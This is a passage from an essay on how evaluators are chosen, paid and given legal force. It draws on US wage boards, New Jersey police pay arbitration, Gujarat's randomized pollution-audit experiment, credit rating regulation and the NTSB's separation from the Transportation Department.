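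Compliance therefore weakened after the wage ceiling became stricter, although long hours and a shortage of workers also made strikes more likely. The labour members objected to the formula but stayed on the board until it closed at the end of 1945. They had reasons to stay unrelated to its wage rulings, since they had promised not to strike during a popular war and their unions were gaining members. According to the University of Oregon's *Little Steel, Maintenance of Membership, and Equal Pay*, most of the public members also sympathised with labour, even as they held wages down.

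### The Wage Stabilization Board, 1951–1952

Many union leaders came out of the war believing that the board had restrained wages far more than profits. When the Korean War brought controls back, President Truman's Wage Stabilization Board began with three members each from labour, employers and the public. In February 1951 the employer and public members outvoted labour and limited wages to 10% above their January 1950 level. The three labour members resigned. Time's *Mobilization Manifesto*, an account hostile to the unions, reported that their departure halted half of the government's machinery for controlling prices and wages. Besides objecting to the limit, the unions complained that a few men from big business were running almost the entire defence programme.

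The walkout succeeded. On 21 April Truman re-established the board with 18 members and authorised it to recommend settlements in labour disputes, as the unions had wanted, and labour returned. Employers' groups opposed the change, and Connexions notes that it was unclear which statute permitted it.

The board's most important dispute came in December 1951, when Truman referred the steelworkers' contract to it. In March 1952 it recommended a wage increase and a modified form of compulsory union membership, over the dissent of its employer members. The recommendation was not binding. The steel companies would not pay the increase unless they could also raise prices steeply, but another agency controlled prices and would allow only a much smaller increase. On 8 April, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the mills, as Federal News Network's *1978*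 (2020) recounts.

In June the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, and the workers struck for 53 days. The settlement gave them wages close to what the board had recommended and gave the companies a larger price rise. The board may have judged fairly well what pay the two sides would accept, but it had no authority over steel prices, and the companies would not agree without a price rise. Steel buyers, who had no part in the negotiations, paid part of the cost.

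Congress blamed the board. In a letter to the Senate on 29 May 1952 (Truman Library, 1952), the President objected to a bill that would have replaced it with a board that had only public members and no role in disputes. That summer Congress passed a law that kept the three-sided membership but ended the board's role in disputes.

The new board could still reject pay rises. The miners' union and coal companies had agreed on a rise of $1.90 a day, and that autumn the board cut it to $1.50. The miners struck, and in December Truman approved the full amount. The board's chairman, Archibald Cox, resigned in protest. Wage controls ended two months later. Truman's decision ended the strike, but other unions learned from it that a strike could reverse a ruling.

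### The Pay Board, 1971–1973

President Nixon froze wages and prices in August 1971 to reduce inflation, then created a 15-member Pay Board to control wages after the freeze. Labour leaders agreed to join only after he assured them in writing that the administration's Cost of Living Council would not overrule the board's decisions. That made the board independent of the council but did not protect labour from the board's other members. In November, they outvoted all five labour representatives and set a 5.5% limit on future wage rises. According to *Laborers Balk at Guidelines; General Strike Is Threatened* (1971), the meat cutters' union proposed a national strike, and construction unions urged George Meany, head of the largest union federation, to leave the board.

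Meany stayed for another four months, perhaps because the limit was less strict than it looked. The board approved first-year rises of at least 15% for coal miners and 14% for railway signalmen. It then rejected an immediate 12% rise for aerospace workers by nine votes to five, according to Time's *Controls*. In March 1972 it refused a rise of about 20% that West Coast longshoremen had agreed with their employers, and allowed about 15%. Meany and two other labour members resigned, and the head of the car workers' union followed. Frank Fitzsimmons of the Teamsters, the lorry drivers' union, was the only labour member who stayed.

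Administration officials had admitted that the board would become meaningless without labour's support, according to The Press' *U.S. Pay Board* (1972). But Nixon (1972), in *Remarks About the Resignation of George Meany From the Pay Board*, defended the longshoremen ruling and signed an order to reorganise the board. It continued with seven members, including Fitzsimmons and one businessman, all of whom now officially represented the public. Edward Livernash, a Harvard business professor quoted in *Experts React to Nixonomics as Labor*, thought the walkout would not affect policy and might prolong the board's life.

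Livernash was closer to the truth than the officials. No general strike followed, and the number of working days lost to strikes fell from about 48 million in 1971 to 27 million in 1972. The comparison overstates the board's success because an unusually large number of contracts, including the longshoremen's, had expired in 1971. Inflation had also slowed, so a 5.5% rise usually bought workers more than it would have a year earlier. The administration abolished the board in January 1973 when it loosened the controls.

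### Settling disputes and limiting wages

Labour's walkouts depended more on whether a board settled disputes or enforced a limit on wages than on the board's legal force. Labour members left an advisory board in 1941 but stayed on a far more powerful one throughout the war. They left again in 1951, returned that year to a board with more power than the one they had left, and walked out again in 1972.

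In a dispute, a board can give each side something. For example, it can set pay below what the union wants and give the union more secure membership than the employer wants. A wage limit, by contrast, is meant to benefit consumers, who are not parties to the dispute. Unions bear most of the cost, and employers have little reason to object unless they need the workers badly. When employers and unions have agreed on a rise, as they had for the miners and longshoremen, the board has to reject a deal that both sides accepted. It then cannot claim authority from the parties' consent and has to rely on penalties and public support.

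Three boards in unusual times cannot establish a general rule, and labour's wartime loyalty may have been due more to the war than to the board. But the histories weaken the idea that giving the affected parties seats on a board guarantees that they will accept its decisions. Labour and employer members could bring their side's consent only as long as they thought their side did better with them on the board.

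### How arbitration of public-sector pay works

Police officers and firefighters in many American states cannot legally strike, so their unions need another way to end a deadlock over pay. State laws often send these disputes to a neutral arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. Specialists call this interest arbitration because the arbitrator sets the terms of a new contract rather than interpreting an existing one. By 1976, according to the National Academy of Arbitrators (1976), 22 states had interest arbitration laws covering at least some public employees, though South Dakota's Supreme Court had just declared its state's law unconstitutional.

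In conventional arbitration the arbitrator may set any award, while in final-offer arbitration each side submits a last offer and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it.

Under final-offer arbitration, a party that exaggerates its position risks losing. Suppose a town offers its police a rise of 4%, the union asks for 8%, and the arbitrator considers 6.5% fair. A conventional arbitrator can award 6.5%, but a final-offer arbitrator must choose between 4% and 8%, and picks 8% because it is closer. If the union had asked for 10%, the town's 4% would have been closer, and the union would have lost.

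Conventional arbitration can give both sides a reason to take extreme positions. If the employer offers 4% and the arbitrator gives equal weight to 6.5% and to the midpoint between the two sides' offers, a union demand of 8% produces an award of 6.25%, and a demand of 10% produces 6.75%.

In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1986), Farber and Bazerman asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases. The arbitrators did not mechanically split the difference between the two sides' offers. Their awards also reflected the facts of the case, and they gave the offers less weight when these were far apart. An arbitrator may therefore pay less attention to a union's wage demand if the union raises it to 10%.

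### The New Jersey police study

New Jersey's 1977 arbitration law allowed researchers to compare conventional and final-offer arbitration. Police unions and their employers could agree to conventional arbitration, but if they did not, the law required final-offer arbitration. Arbitrators for both came from the same state panel. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, collected the offers and awards from the written decisions of the law's first three years, 1978 to 1980. Unions won 65% to 73% of the final-offer cases each year, which led some people to doubt the arbitrators' impartiality.

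Ashenfelter and Bloom saw that impartial arbitrators could produce the same result if unions made more moderate offers than employers did. A conventional award shows roughly what an arbitrator considers fair. If arbitrators apply the same standards in final-offer cases, conventional awards should predict how often each side wins.

A rough version of their test uses each year's averages instead of the study's case-by-case analysis. In 1980 the average employer offer was 5.7% and the average union offer was 8.5%, so the midpoint was 7.1%. Conventional awards that year averaged 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If arbitrators' views of a fair rise follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 30% of them fall below the midpoint, so employers should win about 30% of cases. They won 27%. The table repeats this calculation for each year.

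| Year | Average employer offer | Average union offer | Average conventional award | Employer wins predicted | Employer wins observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 42% | 32% |
| 1979 | 6.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 30% | 35% |
| 1980 | 5.7% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 30% | 27% |

The full analysis found no significant difference between the standards used in the two kinds of arbitration in any year. It also tested directly whether arbitrators treated union and employer offers equally. They appeared to do so in 1979 and 1980 but not in 1978. The 1978 results were hard to explain, but Ashenfelter and Bloom suspected confusion over the new law, because employers had argued, until the courts ruled otherwise, that a limit on municipal spending also capped police pay.

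Unions probably asked for less because they were more afraid of losing than employers were. Because of this moderation, their average rises in 1979 and 1980 were smaller in final-offer cases than in conventional ones, even though they won most of the final-offer cases.

There were only 99 conventional cases in three years, and these disputes may have differed from the rest because both sides had agreed to conventional arbitration. The test shows only that arbitrators treated the two sides alike. If all the arbitrators had set awards too high for towns to afford, or too low to keep good officers, the results could have looked the same.

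New Jersey replaced final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration as the default in 1996, partly because people thought the final-offer method favoured unions. Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025), in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, estimate that final-offer arbitration would have produced slightly higher awards on average for the same cases. They attribute this to the unions' caution, which made their offers more likely to win, and not to bias. So a panel can treat both sides equally and still lose public confidence because one side wins more often.

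### Why jointly chosen arbitrators decide alike

New Jersey gives both parties a list of seven arbitrators, drawn at random from a panel of about 60. Each side may strike up to three names and ranks the others, and the state appoints the remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking. Even if the two sides strike six different names, one remains. Each side can usually block an arbitrator it distrusts but cannot impose its favourite.

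An arbitrator known to favour either unions or employers will lose work because the other side keeps striking the name. In *Arbitrator Behavior* (1987), Ashenfelter argued that this process should leave arbitrators "statistically exchangeable", meaning that knowing which of them has the case does not help predict the award. Kong and colleagues found support for this in 586 final-offer cases between 1978 and 1995. After they accounted for the circumstances of each case, the arbitrator's identity had no detectable effect on the size of the award.

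Arbitrators can still disagree about a particular dispute. When surveys gave them identical hypothetical cases, they made quite different awards. The selection process seems to remove consistent leanings towards one side but leave individual decisions hard to predict.

There is less agreement about why arbitrators' awards become so similar. Arbitrators may copy earlier awards to avoid being struck from future lists, and Ashenfelter and Bloom heard their behaviour described as "following the herd". But Marburger (1994), in *Is Exchangeable Arbitrator Behavior Necessarily Deliberate*, points out that theory predicts similar awards even if arbitrators are not trying to protect their careers. They may be applying the same law to the same evidence.

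The parties give arbitrators a motive for caution. Bloom and Cavanagh (1986), in *An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied how unions and employers ranked the names they received. Both preferred lawyers, people with more experience, and arbitrators who seemed to have favoured their own side before. A decision for one side therefore improves an arbitrator's chances of being chosen by that side and reduces them with the other. These pressures balance only if both sides can reject arbitrators and keep track of past decisions. A police union and a town can do both because they face arbitration again every few years, but a single customer in a dispute with a large company usually cannot.

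### Whether arbitration discourages bargaining

Critics have long warned that binding arbitration makes negotiators stubborn or lazy. If each side expects the arbitrator to split the difference, neither wants to make a concession that would move the midpoint against it. And once the two sides have used an arbitrator, they may rely on one every time. Final-offer arbitration was supposed to solve the first problem by making extreme offers risky.

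In New Jersey, the share of police negotiations that ended in arbitration fell from 49% in 1978 to 34% in 1979 and 30% in 1980. This decline counts against the idea that the parties were becoming dependent on arbitrators, at least early on. Ashenfelter and Bloom thought the parties were learning what arbitrators considered fair and settling accordingly, but still expected at least a quarter of negotiations to end in arbitration after everyone knew the system well.

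The change of method in 1996 is a better test of whether final offers encourage settlement. Kong and colleagues estimate that offers under conventional arbitration were more than twice as far apart as they would have been under the old final-offer rules. Yet the number of arbitration awards hardly changed. Conventional arbitration seems to have made the parties exaggerate in front of an arbitrator without making them much less willing to settle beforehand. The comparison cannot show how often the parties would have settled without arbitration, because both methods were binding and the officers could not strike under either.

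A high settlement rate would not prove that the parties were really negotiating. The economist Vincent Crawford showed that if both sides know exactly what the arbitrator will award, neither will accept less, so they will settle on that figure to save the cost of a hearing. The negotiation is then a formality, because the arbitrator determines the result without hearing the case. The parties have something to bargain over when they are uncertain about the award.

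Bargaining can also move into the arbitration panel itself. Pennsylvania used panels with one arbitrator appointed by each side and a neutral one, much like a small wage board. According to a comparison published by the National Academy of Arbitrators, few disputes settled at the hearing, because the parties wanted to leave their appointees room to bargain. Compromises were reached in the panel's private sessions, and the panel usually issued an award even then. A count of awards would therefore exaggerate how often bargaining had failed.

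### Balance, accuracy and people outside the dispute

Joint selection lets each party reject an evaluator who leans towards its opponent, but parties may also reject one whose correct decisions mostly favour one side. Klement and Neeman analyse this problem in *Does Information About Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy*. Most arbitration is confidential, so parties often know little about an arbitrator except how many cases each side won. Suppose an arbitrator hears ten claims of unfair dismissal and the evidence favours the employer in eight. Eight employer victories would look like bias to the next employee's lawyer, so the arbitrator has a reason to decide two or three of those cases wrongly to keep a reputation for fairness.

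The New Jersey results suggest that such a record can mislead, since unions won about two-thirds of cases even though the arbitrators mostly seem to have treated both sides alike. An arbitrator aiming for an equal number of wins would have had to reject many reasonable union offers, and there is no sign that arbitrators there did this. Unions and employers could inspect the decisions and the parties' offers, so they could judge arbitrators by more than a tally of wins. Publishing the reasons and evidence behind each finding looks like a useful protection against the incentive that Klement and Neeman describe.

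It is harder to establish whether jointly chosen arbitrators decide accurately, because nobody can observe the correct wage rise. Kong and colleagues define it as the rise that would best serve "the interests and welfare of the public", a standard in New Jersey law, and use a statistical model to estimate how far awards fall from it. The typical error is about a quarter of a percentage point under conventional arbitration and just under half a point under final-offer arbitration. Final offers give the arbitrator more precise information, but having to pick one of them reduces accuracy by more than the extra information improves it.

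These errors are small, but the model assumes that arbitrators are right on average. It detects only how awards scatter around the arbitrators' shared idea of a fair wage, so it cannot detect a mistake in that idea. If arbitrators copied one another and all made awards that were too generous, the model would count those awards as accurate.

A shared mistake matters most to people who have no say in choosing the arbitrator. The town is supposed to represent its taxpayers and residents, but officials may care more about this year's budget, or the police union's support at the next election, than about how well the town is policed in five years. Kong and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandre Mas, which found that pay awards affected how many crimes New Jersey police solved and how much crime people reported. Performance seemed to suffer when officers received less than they thought fair.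 The officers could not legally strike, but they could still withhold effort, which left residents with worse policing.

New Jersey requires arbitrators to consider the public interest in order to protect residents, but residents cannot strike an arbitrator from the list for neglecting it. The three wage boards went further and gave the public a third of the seats. Public members used their votes to restrain wages for the sake of consumers, and labour walked out of two of the boards. An evaluator that gives outsiders real influence may lose the consent of one of the parties, and will then need penalties or public support strong enough to replace that consent.

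## Who pays and chooses the evaluator: pollution auditors and credit rating agencies

A union and a town can each reject an arbitrator they distrust, but in many regulated industries only one side has that choice. The company hires and pays its inspector, while the people who live near its factory or buy its bonds have no say. Governments still rely on the findings when they enforce the law. An experiment in India tested what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the inspector. The history of credit ratings bears on the harder question of whether such evaluators go wrong because of who pays them or because the law relies on them.

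### Auditors hired by polluters

The Indian state of Gujarat has a large textile and chemical industry and some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the later experiment.

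Auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity, and one whose report showed a violation could face a fine or closure. The rules for auditors also looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

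The plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Industry representatives cited this neglect when they asked the High Court to abolish the audits, but the court refused.

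### The Gujarat experiment

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities that appeared to need this kind of audit, and randomly moved about half of them to a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of measurement and left a small profit.
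- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that had stayed under the old system, and found that auditors had understated it. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, and the average reading was 0.30 standard deviations too low.

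Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

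The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old system. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants influence the average, and the estimate shrinks from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings.

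Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did only where the plants had reason to expect a penalty. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit.

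The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and re-checking each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus began at every plant in the new system at the same time, so this inference rests on timing rather than a randomized comparison.

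The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the money without measuring more carefully. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody re-checks a few readings. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than measurement costs will be tempted to invent the numbers.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the comparison a straw man, since anyone would expect auditors to be more honest when the polluter does not pick them. The same post says that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings, whereas Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. The two claims can be reconciled, because a government that pays for a school is the customer and has its own reason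 to want an honest audit. The direction of the result was predictable, but the extent of the false reporting and the fall in pollution were not.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but because a court had ordered the audits, the changes also needed the High Court's approval, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, leaving neither the auditors nor the regulator any discretion, and plants have paid a fixed fee.

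Re-checking fared worse. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines required it, but in 2019 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not arranged for anyone to re-measure pollution at the plants. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggested a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, who would have had the most to lose from it.

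The state therefore adopted only the parts of the experiment that cost it least, and nobody has tested this combination. Random assignment makes it harder for a plant to find a lenient auditor, but the plant can still try to bribe the auditor it is assigned, and without re-checks it is unlikely to be caught.

Two other states, Andhra Pradesh and Odisha, considered similar schemes, but in 2019 they still let companies certify their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued its own audit rules. These assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* adds that a government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. Law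 and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could damage the auditors' credibility.

### How credit ratings gained legal force

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The scale runs from AAA down to D, and bonds rated BBB− or better count as "investment grade". Rating agencies at first sold these opinions to investors, who could ignore them.

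According to Demos, a policy group that campaigns for tighter regulation of rating agencies, regulators in the 1930s told American banks to buy only bonds that the main agencies rated investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created a category of officially recognised agencies. Further rules then tied the investments of brokers, insurers, pension funds and mutual funds to those agencies' ratings. The economist Lawrence White told a Senate committee that regulation had given the agencies' judgements "the force of law", and that official recognition had become a barrier to new competitors. At the end of 2000 only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had official recognition.

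Such rules make a high rating worth money even to a buyer who does not believe it. Suppose a bank must hold $8 million of its own capital against $100 million of ordinary bonds, but only $1.6 million if the bonds have a top rating. Because capital is expensive, the bank will accept a lower return on the top-rated bonds, which lets their issuer borrow more cheaply.

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, asked how far legal rules had made bond ratings different from ratings of hotels, restaurants or films. A critic who praises bad films eventually loses readers. Partnoy argued that a recognised rating agency is less likely to lose customers over poor ratings, because it sells both information about the borrower and a "regulatory licence", meaning permission to do something the rules would otherwise forbid or make costly. Customers who need the permission will keep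 paying even if the information is poor.

On Partnoy's account, legal force protects the evaluator from the ordinary penalty for bad work. This danger can arise without anyone interfering with the evaluator, even if it has complete formal independence from government. The American vaccine committee and the WTO's Appellate Body faced a different danger, because the legal force of their findings gave powerful opponents a reason to attack them.

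### A test of the regulatory licence

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, separated the value of the regulatory permission a rating gives from the value of its information. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) of Canada. Investors could already see its ratings, but from then on the ratings also counted under the rules. If investors cared only about information, recognition should have made little difference to bond prices.

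After DBRS gained official recognition, a DBRS rating one notch better than the other agencies' ratings was associated with a fall of about 0.39 percentage points in the interest rate on a company's bonds, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect came mainly from bonds that DBRS rated more favourably than its rivals did. If investors had responded because recognition persuaded them that DBRS was good at its job, its harsher ratings should have mattered too. The effect was also larger near the border of investment grade, where an extra notch can change who may buy a bond.

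The study shows that regulatory permission had a price, but not that being able to sell it made the agencies less accurate, which Partnoy's argument also requires.

### How legal reliance can weaken accuracy

*Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) formally models that step. Investors in the model know how carefully the agency works and pay accordingly, so without regulation the agency has good reason to investigate. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how rules can change this.

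In a simple example, 100 companies want to sell bonds, and 60 are sound and 40 are not. Funding a sound company creates a gain of 10, and funding an unsound one creates a loss of 5. A rating agency can find out which companies are sound for a total cost of 100. Only highly rated companies get funding, and the agency collects the whole gain in fees.

If the agency investigates, it gives high ratings to the 60 sound companies and earns 60 × 10 − 100 = 500. If it gives everyone a high rating without investigating, investors allow for the unsound companies, and the agency earns only 60 × 10 − 40 × 5 = 400.

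Now suppose a rule makes every highly rated bond worth an extra 3 to the banks that hold it. The agency can charge for that extra value too, and it can sell more high ratings if it gives one to every bond.

| What the agency does | Profit without the rule | Profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates and rates only sound companies highly | 500 | 680 |
| Rates everyone highly without investigating | 400 | 700 |

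In this example, the agency stops investigating once the legal advantage exceeds 2.5 per bond. Investors know that the ratings contain no information and buy the bonds for the legal advantage. Only the regulator, whose rule was supposed to keep banks away from risky bonds, is deceived.

In the full model, favouring highly rated bonds always increases the number of high ratings, but a moderate advantage for these bonds may make ratings either more or less informative. For instance, the agency loses a larger fee than before if it mistakenly refuses a sound company a high rating, which can give it a reason to look more carefully. The agency stops gathering information altogether only when the advantage is large enough.

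The example also suggests why ratings might fail for some kinds of bond and not others. If investigation cost 160 instead of 100, a legal advantage of just over 1 would be enough to make the agency stop. Securities built from thousands of home loans are harder to examine than a single company's bonds, and White writes that the agencies "stumbled badly" on these securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

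### Payment by the issuer

Many scholars blame the crisis-era ratings on who paid for them. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, which gave them the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. In *Ratings Reform* (2014), the law professor John Coffee describes one camp that blames payment by issuers and another that blames the regulatory licence, and he sides with the first.

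Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support Coffee's side. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored complex securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that had rated them. In both studies, the same or nearly the same legal rules applied to the ratings being compared, so the rules are unlikely to have caused the difference.

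Ratings also kept some predictive value despite their legal role. Over many decades, companies with low ratings have defaulted far more often than companies with high ones, which would not have happened if ratings were only regulatory licences and carried no information. Partnoy's argument is therefore too strong if it means that legal reliance makes ratings worthless, though reliance could still make them worse.

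Issuers began paying for ratings decades after the first bank rules but before the SEC officially recognised agencies in 1975, so the order of events does not settle the matter. Having investors pay would not have removed every conflict of interest. A fund that may buy only highly rated bonds, but wants the higher interest that risky ones pay, gains from a generous rating as much as the issuer does. Demos reports that large institutional investors tried to use their influence once ratings had become a kind of licence.

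The two explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. Opp and colleagues, in a 2010 draft of their model, concluded that payment by issuers can work when investors want information, but becomes vulnerable once rules depend on the ratings. Gujarat's old audits look like an extreme case. Plants bought them because a court required them, and paid less than it cost to take the measurements the audits were supposed to contain. The legal requirement created customers who did not need accurate audits, and the payment rule let them choose the auditor.

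### Removing ratings from the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, tried to take legal force away from an evaluator, which governments rarely do. Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*, lists ways the Act added to financial regulation, such as more disclosure to investors and a new regulatory agency. Section 939A instead ordered federal agencies to replace the references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness.

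Removing references to credit ratings from federal rules was slow. The Federal Reserve Board alone found 46 references, according to CLMR's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*. The SEC (2014) did not remove ratings from its rules on brokerage firms' finances until January 2014, and the change took effect that July, four years after the Act.

The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) describes three ways in which regulators replaced ratings. They wrote definitions of creditworthiness, required the use of regulatory models, or hired third parties other than rating agencies to set credit standards. The office, a research body within the Treasury, noted that each had difficulties, and some are easy to see. A definition leaves a bank to judge its own investments, even though competition for returns tempts it to take risks. An error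 in a required model affects everyone who must use it. Hiring a new third party raises the same questions as using a rating agency, namely who chooses it and who pays it.

De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, found that strong criticism of section 939A and the difficulty of finding an alternative that everybody would accept shaped the new rules. That difficulty helps explain why evaluators keep their legal force after a failure. Once many rules depend on an evaluator's findings, removing those findings means replacing them with somebody else's judgement.

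Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, concluded that the reforms had failed because regulators had consistently thwarted Congress's intentions. He had argued for removing ratings from regulation since the 1990s, so blaming the way regulators carried it out suited his position. A skeptic of the regulatory licence theory could instead argue that if investors keep using ratings after the law stops requiring them, the law was never the main source of demand. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to compare the accuracy of ratings in areas where regulators actually removed them with their accuracy in areas where regulators did not.

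Removing ratings from regulation may also be the wrong remedy. In another model of bank regulation (Efing 2013), society does best when regulators keep using ratings and discipline the agencies that issue them. Gujarat's experiment similarly kept the audit requirement and changed the auditor's incentives.

### What government assignment can fix

Congress nearly applied the same idea to credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new complex security, so that issuers could no longer shop for a favourable rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the proposal, and issuers still choose their agencies.

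Assigning evaluators by lottery means that a favourable finding no longer helps them win the next contract. This is a large gain where, as in Gujarat, that incentive has corrupted most of their work. But good work no longer brings them more business either, so something else has to reward quality. In the Gujarat experiment, re-checks and a bonus for accuracy did this.

Re-checking works much better for pollution readings than for credit ratings. A college can measure the same chimney ten days after the auditor did, but nobody can observe a bond's chance of default, only whether it defaults. Suppose an agency gives each of 100 bonds a 1% chance of default when the true figure is 2%. If defaults are independent, there is still about a 40% chance that at most one bond will default, which would be consistent with the agency's estimate. In reality, defaults cluster in recessions, so a bad agency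 can look accurate for years.

Random assignment can also waste what an auditor has learned about a company. A financial auditor may need a year to understand a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may suit such cases. But longer assignments give the auditor and the company more time to collude.

The size of the fee needs as much care as the source of the money, and this applies equally to private evaluators of AI companies. A central fund protects evaluators from the companies they judge but makes them depend on whoever sets the rate. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money and set a fee that covered honest work. A government that wanted weak audits could keep assigning auditors at random but let the fee fall below the cost of measurement.

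Governments sometimes want weak audits. 3ie notes that Gujarat's state government strongly emphasized economic growth and ease of doing business, and that many of the state's growing industries were heavy polluters. A government may also be the party under evaluation. Governments sell bonds, as companies do, so a public board that assigned rating agencies to government debt would be choosing who evaluates the government's own finances. Standard & Poor's took away the United States' top rating in 2011, and an agency that relied on the federal government for assignments might have hesitated to do so.

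A lottery that officials cannot adjust partly addresses this problem by stopping them from picking a friendly evaluator for a particular case. But they can still decide who is eligible for the lottery, what standard the evaluator applies, and whether anyone acts on the result. Re-checks by a body independent of the regulator and the industry would make it harder to hide a decline in quality, especially if that body published its readings next to the auditor's.

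## Evaluators inside or outside the deciding department: accident, nuclear and audit oversight

An investigator who works for the department that wrote a safety rule may be slow to conclude that the rule was bad. Moving the investigator out of the department solves that problem, but the department may then ignore the findings. Governments have tried both arrangements for investigating transport accidents and for overseeing nuclear reactors and company audits.

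### Why crash investigators left the Transportation Department

The United States separated crash investigation from rule-making, merged the two, and then separated them again. Congress created an Air Safety Board in 1938, which lasted about 14 months. The Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940 and both investigated crashes and wrote safety rules, according to Aerocorner's *What Is the NTSB?*.

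In 1967, accident investigation passed to a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), inside the new Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and the encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board* notes that the NTSB often investigated the FAA. Lush and Hinton point out in an article of the same title that the board was independent in name but received its money and administrative support through the department.

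In June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB urged the FAA to require a redesigned lock and vents to protect the floor. The FAA let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, ask airlines to make changes voluntarily instead of issuing an order. In March 1974, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

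Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act within a year. It said the board had to be free to criticise other agencies, which no agency could do unless it was completely separate from them. The NTSB left the department on 1 April 1975. Independence alone would not have fixed the DC-10's door, because the board had already made the right recommendation from inside the department and the FAA had declined to impose it.

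### Recommendations the regulator can refuse

The NTSB cannot write a safety rule or fine an airline. But when it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. States, manufacturers and airlines don't have to reply, although the board asks them to.

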